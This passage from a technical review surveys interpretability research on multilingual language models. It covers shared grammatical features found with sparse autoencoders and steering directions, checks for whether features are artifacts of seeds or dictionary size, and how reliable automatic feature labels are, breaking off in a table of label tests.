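Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features in two open models with eight billion parameters each. Over 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while the developers of Aya-23-8B deliberately trained it on 23 languages. The experiment used those 23 languages for both models.

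The categories came from Universal Dependencies. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each property in each language, such as plural number in Polish, to detect the property from activations at the model's middle layer. They summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, so the probes don't identify which word carries the property. They also trained an SAE on the same layer without labels.

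They then looked for the SAE features that most affected each probe. Let $m$ be the probe's score, and let $z_i$ and $z_i'$ be the values of feature $i$ on a sentence with the property and on one without it. The effect of swapping one value for the other is approximately

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The formula multiplies the slope of the score by the size of the change. To make the estimate more accurate, the researchers used slopes from ten points between the two sentences. A few features accounted for most of the effect, so the researchers kept the top 32 for each language and property and compared the lists.

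Two lists had up to about 21 of their 32 features in common, an overlap of 50% when counted as a share of all the features on either list. Two random lists from a dictionary of about 33,000 features would almost never share even one. The overlap between lists for different properties is a better comparison, because some features may affect many probes. That overlap averaged 13.9%, but it reached 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which many languages mark with the same ending. Llama and Aya gave similar results, so even a model trained mostly on English had widely shared features.

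Brinkmann and colleagues next removed features by setting them to zero. Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. Some drop was expected, because they had selected the features for their effect on the probes. It is more informative that the most widely shared quarter accounted for nearly all of the drop.

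Because a probe is separate from the model, they also intervened on features while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Increasing a single feature's value often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely changed anything else. However, the feature usually had to be set far above any value it takes on ordinary text, some interventions produced nonsense, and some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translation. Still, the successful interventions showed that a feature shared between languages can influence what the model writes.

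The SAE may exaggerate the sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it mostly on English text, so it had little chance to learn features that occur only in Chinese or Turkish. To measure how much it missed, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 0 means deleting the activations and 1 means leaving them unchanged, the score was 0.93 for English, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. Some of what the SAE missed in Turkish and Chinese could be specific to those languages.

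### What a shared label covers

The labels mix descriptive categories with comparative concepts. Universal Dependencies gives the Russian and Turkish Datives the same label, although the Turkish Dative also marks destinations. "To school" is *okula* in Turkish, with the Dative, but *v shkolu* in Russian, with a preposition and the Accusative. The Finnish Allative has its own label, so a comparison by label would never pair it with the Russian Dative, even though both match Haspelmath's definition. (Finnish was not among the 23 languages.) Overlap between the features for "dative" in Russian and Turkish could reflect only their shared use for recipients, the whole of each category, or anything in between.

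Grammatical gender illustrates the problem best. Brinkmann and colleagues found that one feature, number 22860, was among the most influential for all 15 languages in the sample that inflect for gender (13 Indo-European languages, Arabic and Hebrew). But nouns with the same meaning can differ in gender across these languages. "Bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and "moon" is masculine in German and feminine in French. The feature can't be a single list of masculine nouns, because no such list is correct for all 15 languages.

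The feature could respond to masculine endings and articles in whatever language the text is in, or to male people, who are usually grammatically masculine in all these languages. The translation experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because its examples contrast people, such as Sam ("he") and Sarah ("she"). Sentences about bridges and moons would distinguish them. If turning the feature up changed the pronoun for Sam but not the one for a bridge, "male person" would be a better label than "masculine gender".

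### Moving a direction from one language to another

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used a method that needs no SAE. They searched for a single direction that controls a grammatical choice in one language and tested whether it controls the same choice in others. The four models had between one and 3.4 billion parameters. Two were explicitly multilingual, and the other two were small versions of Llama. The tests covered 15 languages and three constructions:

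| Construction | English example | Languages | Indo-European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man/men near the cabinet is/are | 12 | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James/Mary lied because he/she | 13 | 10 |
| Missing object | I know that she saw the… / I know what she saw. | 7 | 7 |

In the last construction, a sentence with "that" still needs an object after "saw", but a sentence with "what" can end there. Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency, because "what" fills the role of the missing object.

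To find the direction for number agreement in English, the researchers gave the model a pair of sentences that differ only in "man" and "men". Let $b$ be the activations at some position in the sentence about one man, $s$ the activations at the same position in the sentence about several, and $a$ a direction of length one. The intervention replaces $b$ with

$$b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a$$

The intervention moves the activations along a direction $a$ until they match those of the other sentence in that direction, and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ unchanged. Training adjusts $a$ until the model continues the sentence about one man with "are". The researchers repeated this for every layer and position, and tested each direction on 100 new pairs. They then applied the English direction to Italian pairs such as *l'uomo* and *gli uomini*, "the man" and "the men", and checked whether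 the verb changed from *è* to *sono*.

A direction might also change the output for an irrelevant reason, so Boguraev and colleagues added controls. In one, they kept the sentences but measured the effect on unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", which should not respond to number. In another, they applied the direction for one construction to a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in either control for all four models and all three constructions.

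They also checked whether the directions merely translated particular words. A direction that only linked "is" to *è* would fail on other verbs, but the directions for number agreement also worked on "has" and "have" and their equivalents. The results for missing objects pointed the same way but were mostly not significant. For pronouns, they had no alternative words to test.

Boguraev and colleagues used a database of syntactic properties to measure how much pairs of languages differ. Pairs that differed more showed less transfer at all nine positions they examined. Whether two languages belonged to the same family predicted transfer less consistently. The cause is uncertain, because languages with similar grammars also tend to share related words and written fragments, which a model may process as the same tokens. Shared spelling can't explain all of the transfer, since some occurred between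 languages with different scripts.

Some languages were hubs, with a lot of transfer to and from other languages. These were mainly languages that resemble many others in the sample. For two of the constructions, the amount of training text mattered less than this similarity. For pronoun gender, hub status correlated almost as strongly with the amount of text (0.72) as with similarity to other languages (0.85). Each correlation uses only 7 to 13 languages, so none is strong evidence.

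### How to interpret partial transfer

An English number direction has some effect in Italian, but the distance between languages matters, which suggests that languages share some of their machinery for number but not all of it. This is compatible with both Haspelmath and Spike, because similar languages have similar descriptive categories and also share more of the properties in a cluster.

Geometry offers a further explanation. Suppose the activations for two Italian sentences differ by a distance $d$ along the direction that controls Italian agreement, and the English direction is at an angle $\theta$ to it. The intervention transfers only the part of the difference that lies along the English direction, which is $d\cos\theta$. Of that, only a share of $\cos\theta$ moves the activations the way Italian agreement requires. The useful shift is

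$$d\cos^2\theta$$

At 45 degrees this is half the full distance. One category stored along slightly different directions in two languages would therefore produce partial transfer, and so would two categories that share some uses. Completely unrelated directions are a much less likely explanation, because $\cos^2\theta$ for random directions averages only 1 in 2,048 in the smaller Llama model, which has 2,048 dimensions.

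The examples make it even harder to tell these cases apart. "The man" and "the men" are typical singulars and plurals, and all 12 languages in the number test classify them the same way. Transfer on such sentences shows that the model's number categories agree on typical cases, but it is little evidence that they agree on less typical ones. Boguraev and colleagues did not test Arabic, which has a separate dual form for exactly two, but they note that poorer transfer from English to Arabic could reveal that something differs without showing that the dual was responsible.

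The pronoun test has the same weakness as the gender feature. Mandarin has no grammatical gender, and its words for "he" and "she" sound alike and differ only in writing. The test could include Mandarin because its sentences identify a person as a man or a woman, using titles like "Mr" in the Mandarin versions. Transfer between Mandarin and Spanish is therefore evidence that the model has a shared category for a person's sex, not for grammatical gender.

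The much broader distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences also generalises partially. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, averaged the activations for each kind of sentence in 25 models and used the difference between the averages as a direction. This direction separated the two kinds across many English constructions and, to some degree, across languages. A direction that worked in both Russian and English would have to depend on whether a sentence broke the rules of its own language, rather than on a fixed list of bad word orders, because Russian speakers can say the equivalent of "Misha student" and English speakers can't.

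### Languages and categories the tests left out

Neither multilingual study included any of the languages central to the dispute over nouns and verbs, such as Mundari, Tagalog or the Salish languages. Brinkmann and colleagues included eight non-Indo-European languages: Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. Boguraev and colleagues included only three, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and used them only for pronouns.

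The tests also didn't cover the categories in that dispute. Number, gender and tense are properties of words that already belong to a class, so finding them in a model doesn't show how it separates nouns, verbs and adjectives. Linguists disagree about how to separate these classes in Mandarin, but an annotator has to give each word a single label. If the annotator labels the word for "big" an adjective, a probe trained on the labels will learn to do the same. Its success would show that the annotator's category can be recovered from the activations, but a probe trained on the opposite decision might succeed equally well.

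The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of grammar in language models that appeared by July 2025. Most were about English, only a few dealt with differences between types of language, and 19% used interventions.

Adding Salish or Mundari would bring another difficulty because little text exists in these languages. Graichen and colleagues found that models' accuracy on grammatical tests rose by about seven percentage points for each step up a scale of a language's digital support. An English noun feature might fail in Mundari because the model divides Mundari words differently or because it has learned too little Mundari. Boguraev and colleagues guarded against this confusion by first testing whether each model could complete the sentences correctly. Accuracy was at least 90% in 115 of 128 cases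 and fell below 80% only once. A test on a disputed language would need a similar check.

Even with more languages, these methods could not discover a category that has no name. Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction to switch between two words they had chosen, so the method could find only distinctions they already had in mind. Brinkmann and colleagues used an SAE that learned its features without labels, but they examined only features that affected a probe for a labelled property. For the translation experiment, they then picked the features whose activity was easiest to interpret. They would not have examined a feature that 20 languages shared but that matched no label.

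Even so, the method could suggest what to investigate. If a feature affects the plural probes in many languages but repeatedly fires on the same kind of singular noun, its category may differ consistently from the annotators'. Researchers could also cluster words by their activations without using labels, though someone would still have to interpret the clusters.

### Separating a shared category from overlapping ones

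A better design would use sentences in which the candidate categories disagree. Russian and Finnish provide them. Both languages mark the recipient in "I gave the book to my brother", with the Dative and the Allative respectively. "I am cold" takes the Dative in Russian but not the Allative in Finnish. "Onto the table" takes the Allative in Finnish but not the Dative in Russian. Three possible features would behave as follows:

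| Phrase | Feature for recipients | Feature for the Russian Dative | Feature for both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian "to my brother" | fires | fires | fires |
| Finnish "to my brother" | fires | silent | fires |
| Russian "I am cold" | silent | fires | fires |
| Finnish "onto the table" | silent | silent | fires |

A test that used only recipients could not distinguish the left-hand column from the right-hand one, but with all four phrases, each feature has a different pattern. The researchers would choose the phrases by meaning, from translations of the same sentences, so no annotator would have to decide beforehand which cases are datives. Haspelmath recommends such translations for comparing languages because nobody is likely to mistake a particular sentence for a category. The same approach would work for word classes, for instance with Tagalog sentences in which the words for "man"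 and "working" swap places.

Testing for number requires sentences in which grammatical form and meaning disagree. Turkish nouns stay singular after a numeral, so "three men" is *üç adam*, literally "three man". In English, "scissors" is plural even for one pair. A feature for quantity should fire on *üç adam* but not on "scissors" when it refers to one pair, while a feature for plural form should do the reverse.

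Languages that lack a category can also help test whether a label fits. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares languages that differ in whether the verb must agree with its subject. This comparison separates two mechanisms a model might share across languages: a general one that uses the subject to predict the verb, and a specific one that selects the verb's ending. English needs both, but Mandarin verbs have no ending to select. If a direction found in English also affected Mandarin verbs, it would probably belong to the general mechanism, and "agreement" would be the wrong label for it.

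Observing when a feature fires would not be enough, because the model might not use the feature. A researcher could learn a direction from Russian recipients, as Boguraev and colleagues did for other constructions, and then apply the direction to each of the phrases. The recipients would have to differ in length, spelling and vocabulary, so that the direction could not rely on any of these. If the direction changed the endings of Finnish recipients but not the ending of "table", the model would share the meaning of "recipient" between the two languages and handle the rest of each case separately.

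If it also changed "table" and worked for "I am cold" in Russian, the model would have merged the Dative and the Allative into one category. Each use of that category would be familiar to speakers of Russian or Finnish, but neither language's grammar has a single category that covers all of them.

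## Checking whether the extraction method made the feature

If a feature covered both the Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative, the model might have merged the two cases, or the SAE might have merged two features that the model keeps separate. Four checks help distinguish these possibilities: retraining the SAE from another random starting point, changing its size, running it on an untrained network, and looking for a larger structure that the feature is only part of.

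### Retraining with another seed

An SAE's training starts from random numbers generated from a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, the seed should not affect which ones the SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and only the seeds differed.

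The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that gives each feature in one SAE a partner in the other and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. This similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Chance would almost never produce such a match, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia 160M's 768-dimensional activation space typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

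The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 with it.

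In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for every feature in one SAE, counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. They found that 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The overlap is higher than in the Pythia experiment, probably because the dictionaries were half the size and the matching rule ignored the encoders.

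Retraining once is a weak test of a single feature. A feature that reappears in half of all runs will be missing from one new run half the time, but from all of five new runs only about 3% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable features matter. They removed random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable ones four times as large because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features but only 11% of the stable ones. On this evidence, an unmatched feature that fails the check is more likely to represent a substring than an unfamiliar concept.

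A failure doesn't mean that the SAE found nothing. The unstable features of different SAEs were concentrated in nearly the same part of the activation space, which had relatively few dimensions. SAEs can describe the same space using different directions, just as one surveyor might map a field by distances north and east and another by distances northeast and northwest. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they found for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A researcher whose feature fails should therefore drop the claim about that particular direction, but may still find something real in the space around it.

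### Changing the size of the dictionary

SAEs that differ only in their seeds have the same training objective, so an artifact that the objective favours can reappear in every run. Changing the dictionary size can expose some of these artifacts.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. For each feature in a larger SAE, they looked for a similar direction in a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". When the researchers added unmatched features to the smaller SAE, its reconstructions usually improved, so it had been missing information. Adding features that did have a counterpart tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then counted the same information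 twice.

A feature that is missing from a smaller dictionary may therefore be real. Features in a large dictionary that resemble several features in a small one are more suspicious. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can reconstruct a blue square by using "blue" and "square" together. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination and use only "blue square". Both reconstructions are perfect, but the training objective rewards the larger dictionary for using one active entry instead of two. The SAE will learn "blue square" as a unit even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

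An unmatched feature could be a merger of this kind, made of familiar parts that nobody would think to put together. To take such features apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something their named parts leave out.

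In the opposite change, called splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several in a large one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with separate features for words that start with "l" and with "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on only a few SAE features, then added one more. If the extra feature clearly improved the probe's accuracy, they counted it as another part of the same category. Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts, though one part may be hard to name without the others.

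Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they call absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction $s$ and everything else about the word "short" as a direction $w$, both of length one and at right angles. Its activation on "short" is $s + w$. An SAE can reconstruct this using two features, each at strength 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. It can also use a single unit-length feature along $s + w$. Since $s + w$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, that feature needs a strength of about 1.41, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is just as good, and the "starts with S" feature no longer has to fire on "short".

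In Gemma, one feature fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model had represented the first letter of "short", but the SAE had put that information in the feature for the word instead of the "starts with S" feature.

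Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

Absorption can make a human category look like a non-human one, because the feature has exceptions that no person would make. A researcher who suspects that a feature represents a particular category can train a probe for that category, list the tokens that the probe detects but the feature doesn't, and check whether other features supply the missing direction on those tokens. If they do, the exceptions come from the SAE. If the feature doesn't suggest a category, the researcher can train a smaller SAE, where absorption is less common, and check whether the exceptions disappear.

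### Dictionary sizes and linguistic criteria

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields the one correct list of features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. Similarly, linguists can divide Chamorro words into two main classes or three, depending on which tests they use, and neither division has to be wrong. A single feature for "starts with L" and a pair of features for uppercase and lowercase L can also both be accurate.

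The comparison fails because a linguist's tests define even an unfamiliar word class, while a dictionary size doesn't define an unmatched feature. Anyone can apply "does this word take the prefix *ma-*?" to a new word and see why it belongs to a class. A dictionary size is only a number, and we can't predict from it which distinctions will appear when we double it. Adding a linguistic test can only divide the existing classes further, whereas enlarging a dictionary can also merge "blue" with "square". Two linguists who apply the same tests to the same sentences should also get the same classes, but two SAEs of the same size may share fewer than half their features.

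### Running the method on an untrained network

An SAE will find features in the activations of a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They automatically labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels. In the largest model, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained one. When they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores fell to near chance.

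The exact cause is uncertain, but a random network still receives real text. Every occurrence of "Paris" enters it as the same list of numbers, and some of that regularity remains after the random layers. An SAE can then find a direction that is active on "Paris", and the label "the word Paris" will describe it accurately.

The trained and random networks did differ in the variety of tokens that activated their features. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by entropy:

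$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed lower in the random networks. But the features from the noise experiment also had high entropy, so an unmatched feature that fires on many different tokens could be abstract or meaningless.

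Heap and colleagues compared averages over many features. To check a single feature, a researcher can look in the random network's SAE for one that fires on the same tokens. Comparing the features' directions wouldn't help, because the two networks have unrelated activation spaces. If there is a match, the text and the network's design are enough to explain the feature, and its label is no evidence that the model learned anything. If there is no match, training probably contributed to the feature.

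Retraining SAEs with different seeds reveals some problems that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, the labels could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply.

A related control, used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the trained network but randomises either the SAE's feature directions or its patterns of activity. These random versions scored about as well as ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. A good average score on these tests is therefore weak evidence for any individual feature.

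### Pieces of a curve

Some concepts have values that form a sequence or a cycle, such as temperatures or days of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents many of these concepts as curved shapes, called manifolds. The activations for days of the week form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

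An SAE can use only straight directions, so it has to approximate a curve. Suppose a concept is a circle with its points spread evenly around the centre, and the SAE has $k$ evenly spaced directions but uses only the nearest one for each point. If the angle between a point and that direction is $\theta$, the part of the point that remains unexplained is $\sin^2\theta$. The angle is never more than $\pi/k$, and the average over the whole circle is

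$$\frac{k}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/k}^{\pi/k}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{1}{2}-\frac{k}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{k}$$

| Directions | Part of the circle each one covers | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 5% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% |

A larger dictionary can thus improve the reconstruction by cutting the circle into smaller pieces, even if the model has no additional concepts. The SAE could also rebuild the circle perfectly from four directions by combining two at a time, just as going 0.87 miles east and 0.5 miles north takes you to a point one mile away. But nearly every point would then need two active features instead of one, and an SAE can use only a few at a time.

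The pieces may have no names even though the whole circle has one. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, and four directions can't divide them evenly. The table shows which days would activate each feature if one direction pointed exactly at Monday, and which would if another seed turned all four directions by 40 degrees.

| Feature | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
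| 1 | Monday | Monday, Tuesday |
| 2 | Tuesday, Wednesday | Wednesday, Thursday |
| 3 | Thursday, Friday | Friday, Saturday |
| 4 | Saturday, Sunday | Sunday |

English has a word for the weekend but not for Tuesday and Wednesday together, so someone who examined only the Tuesday-and-Wednesday feature might conclude that the model has an odd category of its own, when the model is only representing the days of the week. Both sets of features leave the same share of the variation unexplained, about 18%, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either.

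Retraining would not reveal the problem in this case. Each direction in the first set has a cosine of 0.77 with its counterpart in the second, so they would count as the same feature under the usual threshold of 0.7, even though they fire on different days. Less even divisions can fail the test, as the features in the artificial plane did.

Real SAEs are messier than the example. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found that all of them spread each shape over many partly redundant features. The features for days mostly responded to single days. Some features for years fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. A feature that fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 looks strange until someone finds the features for the other digits.

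To find the other pieces, a researcher needs to know which features fire together and which avoid each other. Similar directions are a poor guide, since pieces of one circle can be at right angles. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make a related point: an overlap between two directions has no effect on the reconstruction if the two features are never active together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used a model from physics, the Ising model, which gives every combination of active and inactive features a probability:

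$$\log p(s) = C + \sum_i r_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, $r_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the connection between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for the other features. Two features tend to exclude each other if $J_{ij}$ is strongly negative, as they would if each covered a different piece of a circle, and tend to fire together if it is strongly positive, as they would if the SAE used several directions at once for each point. A group of features with strong connections of either kind may represent a single shape.

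The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was. If an unmatched feature belongs to such a group, the feature is an artifact, but the shape it belongs to may be real, so the researcher should try to label the group. Finding no group is weaker evidence that the feature stands alone, because features that respond to several things blur the pattern. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround until researchers have tools designed to find shapes.

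### Whether the instability can be fixed

Some researchers think that better SAEs would solve much of the problem. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely measure how similar the dictionaries from different runs are. With suitable design choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 on language-model activations. A given feature may still match poorly, since a dictionary would also average 0.80 if three quarters of its features matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.30.

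The design of the SAE does make a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on the same layer of GPT-2:

| How the SAE limits activity | Active features per token | Variation explained | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a fixed number of the largest activations | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% |
| Learns a separate threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% |
| Penalises total activity | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% |

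Longer training helped less. With up to ten billion tokens, the share of unstable features in the main design levelled off at about 8%. A more successful method was to collect features from several runs, keep those that reappeared most often and briefly train the resulting SAE. That SAE explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

These improvements make an SAE more consistent, but a consistent SAE can still be wrong. For example, it could absorb "starts with S" into "short" in every run.

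Others doubt that instability is a fault. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs may give different but equally valid descriptions of one shape, as the two divisions of the week do. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that SAEs can function alike without containing the same features.

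If several descriptions of a model are equally valid, a claim about the model has to hold in all of them. Both divisions of the week support the claim that the model represents the days as a loop, but only one supports the claim that it has a concept of Tuesday-or-Wednesday. Likewise, if a feature matches no human category but an equally good dictionary replaces it with features that people can name, there is little reason to think the model has a non-human concept.

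### Features that pass but go unused

A feature that passes every check is probably not an artifact of one seed, one dictionary size or the text alone, but the model may still not use it. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17. By then the model had copied the information about a word's first letter to the position where it would give its answer, so removing features at the word had little effect. A "starts with S" feature at that word in layer 20 could appear with every seed, stay the same at every dictionary size and have no counterpart in a random network, yet removing it would hardly change the model's answer.

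## Checking whether the label or the model has failed

If a feature passes every check on the extraction method and removing it changes the model's output, but nobody has found an adequate label for it, the next step is to find out whether a labeller with better examples or more knowledge could name it. The step after that is to find out whether the model has learned a familiar category badly.

### How labels go wrong

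Automatic labellers often receive only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which can make the label too narrow. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that fires most strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The label "the Titanic" would fit only the strongest examples.

Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests labels by generating texts that fit them and checking whether the feature fires. Texts about "web development instructions" did not activate the feature with that label. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label could fit every example the labeller saw and still fail on new ones.

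Even careful human labels are often too broad to identify a feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) re-examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The experts had used only 235 labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, although the experts' notes record differences between them, such as firing mainly in algebra or in several languages. Some of this sharing is harmless, because a model can carry the same information through many layers. But a researcher who accepts "plural nouns" may never ask why a feature fires on some plural nouns and not others, so a broad label can hide the fact that a feature matches no human category.

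A labeller who looks for a shared topic can miss other patterns, such as misspelling in a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error "missed syntax", and use "missed context" for labels that leave out a shared subject or tone. Their system collects labels from three language models and helps a person inspect the features on which the labels or their scores disagree. Agreement is only a rough guide to a label's accuracy, since the three models may share biases.

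Labellers also need to know the category. Nineteen features in McCann's collection are labelled "plural NPs", short for noun phrases, which few people outside linguistics could have written. Twenty-five others are labelled "promotes singular verbs", which an automatic labeller that sees only the text before a token would have trouble writing, because it describes the feature's effect on the output. The Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until Cammarata looked at what came next in the texts that activated it, which was often the word "boat".

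### How often labels are wrong

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that when OpenAI introduced automatic labelling in 2023, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL got labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues sampled from this top-scoring 0.3%, and even those labels failed on many new sentences.

A more recent estimate comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Its researchers trained models to describe features, and another language model compared each description with the feature's existing automatic label. They then examined the cases that this judge had marked as mistakes:

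| Cause of the apparent mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| The existing label was poor | 43.5% |
| The new description was wrong | 27% |
| The feature fired too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| The judge rejected an acceptable description | 11% |

When the two disagreed, the existing labels were therefore wrong more often than the new descriptions. The error rate among all labels is probably lower than 43.5%, because the researchers looked only at disagreements. The rare features fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, so even a large collection of text may contain too few examples to reveal a pattern.

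Cammarata's figures suggest that better tools can label most neurons that once seemed impossible to label. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata concludes that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons were never arbitrary mixtures.

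The two percentages come from different models and different standards, so the improvement is not all due to better labelling. Cammarata also warns that the result depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. Still, if only a few percent of a modern model's neurons can't be explained, a missing label more often reflects poor labelling than a category people lack. A similar audit would be needed to find out whether the same is true of SAE features.

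Such an audit has to include features that nobody chose for being easy to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers identified fifteen SAE features that carried information about names. Together these explained 31% of the variation in the activations at the end of the sentence, while the whole SAE explained 99.7%. The ten most active features on each sentence explained 84%. Much of the activity therefore lay outside the name features. However, a feature can explain variation without influencing the answer, and some of the variation that the name features missed may have nothing to do with the task.

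### Four tests of a label

Evans and Osada meant their tests to stop linguists from declaring a language flexible based on a few good examples. Labels can also rest on a few good examples, and each test has a counterpart for checking labels.

| Test | For word classes | For a label |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent distribution | Do both kinds of word occur in all the same places? | Does the label fit weak activations as well as strong ones? |
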